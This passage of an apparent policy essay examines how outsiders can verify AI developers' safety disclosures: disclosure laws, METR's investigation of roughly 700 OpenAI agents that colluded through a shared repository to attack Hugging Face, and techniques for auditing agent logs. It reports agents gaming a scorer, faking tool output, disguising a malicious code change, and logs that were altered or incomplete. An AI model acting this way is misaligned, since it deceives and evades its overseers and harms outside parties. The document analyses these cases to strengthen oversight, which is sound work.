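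Food labels illustrate the second problem. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random testing, and hardly anyone was checking the precise figures that shoppers continued to see on every package. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

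Shen and colleagues see the same weakness in California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The law doesn't name an enforcement agency, and penalties would probably come from another state law, which sets them at up to $2,500 per violation. Honest disclosure can also expose a company to copyright or privacy lawsuits, so breaking the law may be cheaper than complying.

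They recommend that a disclosure law name a responsible agency, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation. SB 53 meets the first condition, since the attorney general enforces it. It is unclear whether the state has enough specialists. The penalties are higher than under AB 2013 but still small for the largest companies. Based on its revenue for the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes. An embarrassing incident report could cost a developer preparing to sell shares far more than the fine for withholding it.

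Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a violation. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Outsiders can make such accusations about a public release, but they would have little chance of spotting a false statement in a quarterly summary. An employee could spot one, and SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who report violations to the attorney general. That protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a wrong figure may not be protected.

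Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to implement SB 53, describe a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. SB 53 is much more specific about the companies' part. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's versions, shows that an earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The final text requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but it doesn't require the office to check the quarterly summaries or expressly entitle it to the transcripts behind them.

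## Inspection by outside people

In summer 2026 OpenAI let three outside researchers read transcripts of its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

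Starting on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they found they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

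The agents worked out within hours how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject strings obtained that way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings.

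These findings corrected two earlier beliefs. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had thought only one or two agents were involved. OpenAI had also reported in July that its agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The motive matters for prevention because a developer that believed the July explanation might protect the solutions better, which would have done little to stop agents that could already produce the strings.

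At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool output that the agents had faked. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, adds in a summary with the same title that the faking seemed aimed at fooling the scorer and only rarely at deceiving people. Anyone who later relied on the faked output would still be misled, whatever the agent's motive.

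### How OpenAI chose the records

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. It gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August, when they asked how it had put the data together, and again on 15 and 16 August, after they had pointed out gaps. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set and came from a search for agents that had used the main message board.

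Investigators who see only transcripts with signs of a break-in, as in the first selection, can't work out what share of the agents on the board stayed out of the attack. The second, larger selection let METR estimate that about 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) took part. METR also traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts, and estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

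The investigators also received the contents of the board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed METR to quote thirty passages of the agents' reasoning and required paraphrases of the rest. METR states that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but most company reports don't indicate whether anything important is missing.

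### What METR could not check

OpenAI's own report is shorter than METR's (37 pages against 91) but covers a longer period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI describes agents using the repository to communicate in May and causing an outage in early July. It admits that it missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the report contains almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words, which the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises.

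Readers therefore need METR's report to understand the agents and OpenAI's to understand the company's mistakes. Only METR's report comes from outsiders. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding. OpenAI also used METR's findings in its report, so agreement between the two reports shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

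METR had little evidence from before the attack. The agreed period began on 26 June, but METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the repository, which erased the messages on an earlier board. For the days between those dates, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

The agreement also left out three questions about alignment that were on a list METR had published in July of what such an investigation should cover: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Six of the seven questions METR agreed with OpenAI resemble items on that list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. Without answers to the three omitted questions, readers know a great deal about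 the week investigated but little about what the models would do at other times.

Experiments could have helped with the second topic, but about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that METR couldn't use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers had no access either. METR therefore couldn't edit the evidence in the transcripts and rerun the model on them. Anthropic used this method to discover that its first explanation of its own break-ins was incomplete.

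Finally, the investigators could read only a tiny part of what they received. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour, three people working ten hours a day for six days can read 3.6 million. At two million tokens per transcript, they would finish fewer than two of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR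 couldn't rule out that the model had lied.

METR considers that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, so Semafor is too harsh in treating the episode as a failed test of the idea that people will have their own AI to counter rogue AI. But using AI to investigate would be least reliable if the models doing the reading were biased in favour of the models under investigation. Using a different company's model for part of the work would reduce this risk.

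### Reviews, monitor tests and embedded evaluators

Outsiders can also examine a developer's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work (METR, 2026). METR (2026) also used unpublished material to review the section of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

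Such a review is good at finding weak arguments but worse at finding missing facts, because the reviewers start from the evidence the developer gives them. It can also come late. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5.

Testing the monitors gives readers of a transparency report an outside measurement of recall, which they badly need. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors, with the results described earlier, and METR published a summary in March. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week test that a METR employee and a Redwood employee carried out at OpenAI. The testers found several new weaknesses in both cases, but the tests don't show how often models try to exploit such weaknesses.

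In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By mid-October Anthropic had an arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

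METR's terms with Anthropic are better than those it had at OpenAI in August. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and it can remove information only in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR is also investigating Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic found the fourth while preparing material for METR.

METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. It can therefore compare what Anthropic reports about its tests and internal use with the underlying records, but it probably can't do the same for the millions of banned accounts or for agents that misbehave while working for customers. A transparency report could pass METR's inspection and still be wrong about customer traffic, the part that concerns the public most.

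Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access than METR but may also publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter of the August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons. If SecureBio publishes nothing, outsiders won't know whether it found nothing of interest or Anthropic refused permission.

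Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to NDTV, all the partnerships except METR's are at an early stage. OpenAI's three-week test of its monitors gave outsiders useful access, but to a much smaller part of the company than METR can see at Anthropic.

| Type of access | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
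|---|---|---|
| Investigation of one incident | What the agents did and what reasons they wrote down | Other incidents, and anything outside the agreed questions |
| Review of a Risk Report | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the developer left out important evidence |
| Test of the monitors | How many of the testers' attacks the monitors miss | How often models misbehave in ordinary use |
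| Work inside the company | Whether published accounts match internal records | Records that are off limits, such as customers' transcripts |
| Outsiders' own tests of a model | How the model behaves in those tests | What it has done elsewhere |

### Tests without the developer's logs

An outside organisation that tests a model on its own systems creates its own transcripts, so the developer can't choose which ones it sees. In 122 runs in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions. These occurred in 10 of the runs (8%), but with so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be from about 4% to 15%.

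The institute's figures include a denominator, which most developers' incident reports lack. Readers still have to distinguish actions from runs, because dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give nearly 16%, almost twice the share of runs in which anything went wrong.

The rate of misbehaviour in outsiders' tests is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves for customers, for the same reasons as a rate from a developer's own tests. But it can reveal a gap in the developer's account. If a developer reports finding no unauthorised actions in similar tests, and outsiders find them in one run out of twelve, the developer's monitors may be missing something or its tests may be too easy.

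Outside testers still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. They can test released models without an invitation, though they may need legal protection. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports that speakers at a 2024 workshop called for this protection, known as "safe harbors". Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already had legal protections and established ways to report them.

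### Access that the law requires

Everything OpenAI gave METR in August was voluntary. The September White House accord, in which leading AI companies committed to external auditors, is also voluntary. A company could therefore agree to an inspection after a minor incident and refuse one after a serious one. The public would then mostly see inspections that the company expected to survive.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. This would make it harder for developers to avoid inspection altogether, but they can release new models more often than once a year. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, so an annual auditor might examine a model that the company had already replaced. An audit would also prove little if the auditor only checked whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, which may be vague.

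A registry of auditors, such as California's, can help the public find out who does this work. A registered auditor would still need access to the developer's logs to check the reported figures.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models, and fine those that give incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough to assess whether a provider complies with the law, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It could therefore ask OpenAI about the topics that METR's agreement excluded, such as how well the company's safeguards worked.

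However, officials have to know what to ask for. METR found gaps in its first set of transcripts because its staff worked with the data and could question the people who had selected it. An official who receives 285 transcripts in reply to a letter may have no reason to suspect that hundreds of relevant ones are missing. Regulators would do better to ask for the search terms as well as the transcripts, and to visit the company if the two don't seem to match.

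On the forum LessWrong, a reader discussing METR's report under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* proposed that AI companies give a neutral party access and editorial independence similar to what the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. If companies refused, lawmakers could make investigations compulsory for incidents above a certain severity. Developers would then no longer choose when an inspection happens and what it covers, but only for incidents that someone outside the company knows about.

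### Employees who speak out

Employees can reveal incidents that a developer never reported, or point out what a report omits. David Robinson was unusually well placed to do this. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of its safety reports for 12 major model releases, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October.

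Robinson criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He blamed the company's culture. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

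OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. It also said it was strengthening security in its test environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. This only partly answers Robinson's charge of carelessness. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI sometimes slows down, but several of them came after its agents had attacked or probed other organisations' systems, which is the pattern Robinson described.

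His criticism concerns how OpenAI develops its models. As reported, he didn't identify a false figure or a missing incident in any of the reports he worked on, so his resignation is weak evidence that they were inaccurate. His silence about missing incidents is also weak evidence that the reports were complete, because a former employee who names an unpublished incident may break a duty of confidentiality.

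Whistleblowers are most useful for showing that a report left something out. They usually can't say how common such omissions are, since each employee sees only part of the company and those who go public may have seen the worst of it. They can also be mistaken, and outsiders often have no way to check.

Embedded evaluators could make it easier for employees to raise such concerns. NDTV reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. An employee could then tell an evaluator which records to look at instead of giving documents to a journalist, and the evaluator could check the employee's claim before publishing anything. This would work only if employees trusted that their managers wouldn't find out who had spoken.

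### Objections to outside inspection

Critics doubt that inspectors can be independent if the developer selects them. One LessWrong reader argued that METR's August report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could remove content and decide whether to invite METR again. METR admits that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

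METR's report is best understood as independent in its conclusions but not in its scope. METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and described the limits of its own access. Its record with Anthropic is also encouraging, since it criticised the February Risk Report in May and received much wider access in October. But one case doesn't show that developers will generally tolerate criticism, and companies that reject a strict evaluator may do so without anyone hearing about it.

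Payment is easier to deal with. METR took no money from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so nonprofits can pay for at least some inspections themselves. Accenture's position is more difficult. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

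A developer could avoid much of this conflict by paying into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire inspectors. The developer then couldn't replace an inspector whose findings it disliked.

Companies have a stronger case for confidentiality. An inspector's report could expose trade secrets or help attackers, and inspectors can be attacked themselves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that no sensitive information was reached. Even so, each organisation that holds a developer's unpublished records gives attackers another place to steal them from.

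The same information can be both a trade secret and important for judging risk. OpenAI removed details from METR's report about how the main model in the attack was trained and used. Those details might have helped readers understand why the model behaved as it did. METR's right to dispute Anthropic's redactions is a reasonable compromise, because readers at least learn that the two sides disagree. A regulator with its own access to the full text could settle such disputes without making the information public.

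The remaining problem is that there are too few inspectors. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks, to which Anthropic had compared itself, have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and some things would go unreviewed.

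Krell is right if the task is to examine everything. Inspectors can achieve more if they concentrate on a developer's published claims and draw their own random samples to test them. Six people could test a monitor's recall or check whether a table of incidents matches the company's internal list. They would be much less likely to discover a kind of misbehaviour that nobody at the company had recorded.

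Large consulting companies could supply many more inspectors than nonprofits, but they are more likely to do other business with AI developers. Governments could train their own staff, though this would take years. Until then, the most independent inspectors will probably be able to check only a small part of what developers report.

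## Testing whether the records are complete and unaltered

Suppose a developer reports that its staff confirmed 36 cases of deleted files among 10 million transcripts. The statement could be wrong because someone altered the transcripts, some never entered the log, reviewers mislabelled them, or someone miscounted the labels. Inspectors need a different test for each type of error.

| Claim | How to test it | What the test can miss |
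|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the records | Compare them with a fingerprint published at the time | Changes made before the fingerprint |
| The log omits nothing | Compare it with records that someone else keeps | Activity that neither record covers |
| The labels are right | Relabel a random sample | Cases that the inspectors don't recognise either |
| The total follows from the records | Recount, or check a mathematical proof of the count | Wrong labels and missing records |

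The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly checks whether countries' declarations about their nuclear material are correct and complete (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Completeness is usually harder to check, because an omission gives the inspector nothing to look at.

A statement also has to be precise enough to test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, wants four things settled before anyone examines the records: which policy applies, which actions and period the claim covers, which records would determine whether it is true and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict. Testing OpenAI's statement that its monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic would require exact dates, a definition of coding traffic, and a count of total coding traffic from a source other than the monitoring system.

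### Publishing a fingerprint of the log

With a *cryptographic commitment*, a developer fixes the contents of its log without showing them to anyone:

1. At the end of each day, the developer runs that day's log through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string. The widely used function SHA-256 always gives 64 characters.
2. The developer publishes this string, the log's fingerprint.
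3. Months later, an inspector receives the log and runs the same function on it.
4. If the two strings match, the log is the same as on the day of publication. If anyone has changed even a comma, the new string will look completely different.

Nobody knows a practical way to make a second log with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint also doesn't reveal the log's contents, provided the developer mixes in random data so that outsiders can't test their guesses.

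An inspector may want to check one transcript without receiving the other 9,999,999. The developer can therefore hash each transcript separately, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one hash remains. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*. To prove that a transcript was among the 10 million, the developer supplies the 24 hashes (768 bytes) needed to recalculate the final one.

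Commitments can also help where developers delete transcripts after 30 days, because the developer can keep each transcript's hash. A customer who saved a copy could then prove that it matches the logged transcript. If neither the developer nor the customer has a copy, the hash still shows that a transcript is missing. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses hashes of sensitive values so that an operator can disclose the values later without storing personal data in bulk.

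According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a published fingerprint shows that a file existed in a certain form by the time of publication, and makes any later change detectable. A developer that publishes fingerprints once a quarter has up to three months to edit its log before publishing them, so daily publication is much better. A fingerprint also does not show whether the contents are true; the transcripts with faked tool output from the attack on Hugging Face would still have matched their fingerprints.

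### Logs that can only grow

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea of linking timestamps with hashes to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta. The largest application is *Certificate Transparency*, which protects website certificates. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the site. If an authority issues a false certificate, an attacker can use it to impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency therefore records certificates in public, append-only logs, whose operators can add entries but can't remove or change old ones unnoticed. The bank can search these logs for certificates it never ordered.

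Each log is a growing Merkle tree that allows two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. A consistency proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. If observers also compare the fingerprints they receive, they can catch an operator who shows different versions of the log to different people. *Right to History* (2026) notes that this system now protects billions of certificates and that an earlier design for such logs needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events.

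An AI developer could publish the hashes of its transcripts in the same way. If it later removed an embarrassing run from July, it could no longer give a regulator a valid consistency proof connecting July's fingerprint with September's, so the regulator could detect the change without reading any transcripts. But someone outside the company has to hold the old fingerprints, because a developer that controls both the log and every copy of its fingerprints can replace them all.

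The precedent of certificate logging is less encouraging for completeness. Major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker, but an AI agent can still edit a wiki or break into a server even if its transcript never reaches the log.

### Events that never reached the log

Zhao proves that fingerprints and signatures can't show that a log is complete. Suppose an agent sends emails a and b with permission and email c without it, but the log lists only a and b. The log, its signature and its fingerprint would be identical if the agent had never sent c. An inspector who has only the log therefore can't tell whether every email had permission.

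Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the same problem on a harness, the software that runs an agent and usually writes its log. They made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness protected its log with a chain of hashes, which passed verification in all 28 runs. The researchers also had two AI models from different companies examine 16 agent frameworks. Neither found one that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

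Logs can have gaps even when nobody wants to hide anything. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. These or similar rejections left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although every log looked complete.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues showed people and AI models a mix of unaltered records and records with one careful alteration each. The best AI reader identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered ones. A panel of people identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. An outside investigator who only reads the transcripts a developer hands over is unlikely to do much better.

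A log can also include an event but omit the details that matter. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log showing that an agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or received. An inspector could count such queries but couldn't tell which ones broke a rule.

### Comparing the log with other records

Dai and colleagues then added a second recorder outside the harness to log everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. They compared this record with the harness's own log, treating entries missing from the log as omissions and entries found only in the log as inventions or rewrites. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations. It also reported problems in 15 of 84 supposedly clean records, but these were real gaps left by SWE-agent.

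These are good results, though they come from short programming tasks of at most seven minutes. The recorder also couldn't capture the text of a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model. An AI attacker that knew the rules reused genuine sentences from the log in 35 forgeries, and all of them passed until the researchers changed one line of the checking code.

The researchers also asked the model's provider for its copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the outside record exactly. This comparison protects against a dishonest operator because the provider is a different company. When OpenAI or Anthropic runs agents on its own models, it is both operator and provider and could alter both copies. Outsiders then need records that the developer doesn't control, or that it keeps for another purpose and would find hard to falsify.

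Inspectors could compare a developer's log with its billing records. Customers pay for the tokens they use, so the number of tokens on the invoices should roughly match the number in the log. If the invoices add up to 1,000 billion tokens and the log contains 990 billion, inspectors can ask about the other 10 billion. Some may belong to customers whose contracts prevent the developer from storing anything. But inspectors can't use invoices to find gaps in the records of the developer's tests or its staff's use, where many of the incidents disclosed in 2026 happened.

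Records of computing use cover internal work too. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could count the hours for which chips are active, for example with electricity meters, and compare them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (operations a chip can do in an hour × share of that capacity used)

For example, a chip can do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and a developer declares work that took 1.296 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips ran at 40% of capacity, this work accounts for 900,000 chip-hours. The meters show a million, which leaves 100,000 unexplained. But if the chips actually ran at 36%, the declared work accounts for the whole million. It is hard to estimate the share of capacity used without an error this small, because the share can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware.

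Baker and colleagues designed this check for agreements between states on projects that use thousands of chips for months. It could reveal a secret training run, but it is far too coarse to detect misbehaviour by agents. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of the computing used by 10 million runs of similar size, about 100,000 runs could still be missing from the logs.

Network records are more useful for individual incidents. If every outgoing connection has to pass through a gateway, inspectors can check each connection in the gateway's log for a matching transcript. A mismatch does not always prove misconduct. In a teaching example by Zhao, a mail gateway lists four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao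 would call this email "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. A single proven violation would refute a claim that every email had approval, but confirming the claim requires accounting for every email.

Logs kept by affected third parties are the most independent records, because the developer can't edit them. Auditors test whether a company's books are complete by starting from outside records and looking for the matching entries. Inspectors could similarly pick 100 of the roughly 13,000 edits on DseWiki at random and ask OpenAI for the transcript behind each one. If OpenAI produced all 100, probably no more than about 3% of the edits would lack a transcript. Fingerprints from June would make this test stronger, because OpenAI couldn't invent a missing transcript afterwards. The result would apply only to agents that edited the wiki.

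Inspectors can also rerun a recorded prompt to see whether the model gives the recorded answer. Baker and colleagues explain that the developer must first control several sources of randomness, including how the software groups requests and rounds numbers. Otherwise the model may not exactly reproduce even an accurate record. The developer must also still be able to run the model, which was not possible for the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

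### How many transcripts to read

To test the labels, inspectors have to read transcripts. They should choose the sample themselves, after the developer has published its fingerprint of the records. Otherwise the developer could learn which conversations will be checked while its systems are still producing them, and treat those differently. The inspectors can pick random entries from a numbered list of hashes and ask for the matching transcripts. Any transcript the developer can't produce should count against it.

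The calculation behind the upper bound for a count of zero also gives the sample size. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in a share p of all transcripts, inspectors must read about

n = 3 ÷ (p × r)

random transcripts, where r is the share of cases they recognise. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts therefore requires a sample of about 30,000 if they recognise every case, and twice as many if they recognise only half.

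| How often the behaviour occurs | Sample if inspectors recognise every case | Sample if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

Reading 30,000 short conversations at one minute each would take one person 500 hours, or about 12 working weeks. Reading 30,000 agent runs of two million tokens each would take about three million hours at the reading speed assumed for METR's investigators. AI models would have to do most of this reading, and inspectors would have to test those models with planted cases.

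These samples are only large enough to find one case. To estimate the rate to within about half of its true value, inspectors need around 15 cases, which means about 150,000 transcripts if the behaviour occurs once in 10,000.

The developer's monitor can greatly reduce the number of transcripts inspectors need to read. If 10 million transcripts include 1,000 cases of some behaviour, 800 of them might be among the 100,000 transcripts with the highest monitor scores. One transcript in 125 in that group would then contain a case, and inspectors would need to read only about 375 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one.

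But reading the high-scoring transcripts doesn't reveal how many cases the monitor misses. The other 9.9 million transcripts might contain 200 cases, as in this example, or 10,000. The monitor gives high scores to 80% of all cases if it misses 200, and to only 7% if it misses 10,000, but the high-scoring group looks the same either way. If inspectors also read 3,000 randomly chosen low-scoring transcripts, they will find at least one case about 95% of the time when the monitor has missed 10,000, but only about 6% of the time when it has missed 200. The two samples total fewer than 3,400 transcripts, about a ninth of the 30,000 needed without the monitor.

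To estimate the total number of cases, inspectors have to weight each case they find. If they read 1,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring transcripts and find eight cases, each stands for 100, which gives an estimate of 800. A single case among the 3,000 low-scoring transcripts they read would stand for 3,300 and raise the estimate to 4,100. One chance discovery can therefore account for most of the estimate, so inspectors who find one should read many more low-scoring transcripts before publishing a figure.

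Inspectors can check a developer's own reviewers in the same way. If the reviewers dismissed 20,000 flags as false alarms, inspectors could recheck a random 200 of them without seeing the developer's reasons. If the inspectors judged ten to be real cases, the reviewers would probably have dismissed about 1,000 real cases, though anything from 500 to 1,800 would be plausible.

These checks require the developer to keep the transcripts. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them costs at most about 0.01% as much as generating them, so the main obstacle is privacy. They suggest that large customers could keep their own logs and submit them on request. Alternatively, inspectors could choose a small random sample of hashes, and the developer would store only the matching transcripts for longer.

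### Sealed environments for private transcripts

Even METR, which has the widest access at Anthropic, can't see customers' data. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, could let inspectors analyse this data without reading it. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the operator shouldn't be able to see. In a process called *attestation*, the chip signs a statement that identifies the program running in the enclave by its hash.

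The developer and the inspectors would first agree on a program that reads transcripts and releases only totals. They would then run it on a transcript log with a published hash, and the signed result would show which program had analysed which log. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar procedure for safety tests, where the signed result includes the hashes of the model and the test and goes into a public log.

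In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which outsiders tested one of its commercial models on confidential questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an organisation for auditing AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves on Google's cloud. The trial is good evidence that a developer and outside testers can run this kind of test together, but the testers evaluated the model's answers and didn't inspect any logs.

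*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) comes closer to reading private transcripts. In its test deployment, an AI model in an attested environment wrote an investigation report for the provider. The system recorded the report in a ledger before delivering it, and the user and the provider retrieved identical text. The report didn't repeat the secret used in the test. Such a system lets users see exactly what a provider learns about them, but a small test can't show how well it would work for millions of conversations.

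Companies are also developing a common format for attested records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that TRACE, an open standard for records of agents' activity, moved to the Linux Foundation in August 2026 with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft. Its software library was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but that doesn't show how many companies use it for real work. An agent run without TRACE leaves no TRACE record, so the chief executive of OPAQUE, which developed the standard, goes too far in saying that it can prove what agents actually did.

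Baker and colleagues outline a more ambitious design in which the chips themselves ensure that every run leaves a signed record. This would make unlogged activity impossible or at least very difficult, as browsers do for certificates. However, the only version that exists signs records but doesn't force a developer to keep them all.

All of these methods depend on secure chips. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in the relevant security features of Intel and AMD processors. A developer that owns the building where the chips are also has more opportunities to tamper with them. Replacing four million AI chips with more secure ones at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Existing enclaves may still be good enough for transparency reports, because a company that merely counts carelessly or chooses flattering categories is unlikely to attack its own hardware. They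 would be much less reliable against a government that wants to hide a military project. Chan discusses using attestation to show that a developer uses the system prompt it published, and warns that attestation can slow a system down.

### Proving that a total is correct

Google already calculates totals without seeing individual records, for example from users of its Gboard keyboard and Pixel Recorder app. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes two ways to do this, using enclaves or cryptographic protocols. These methods protect users' privacy but don't show that the total includes every record it should.

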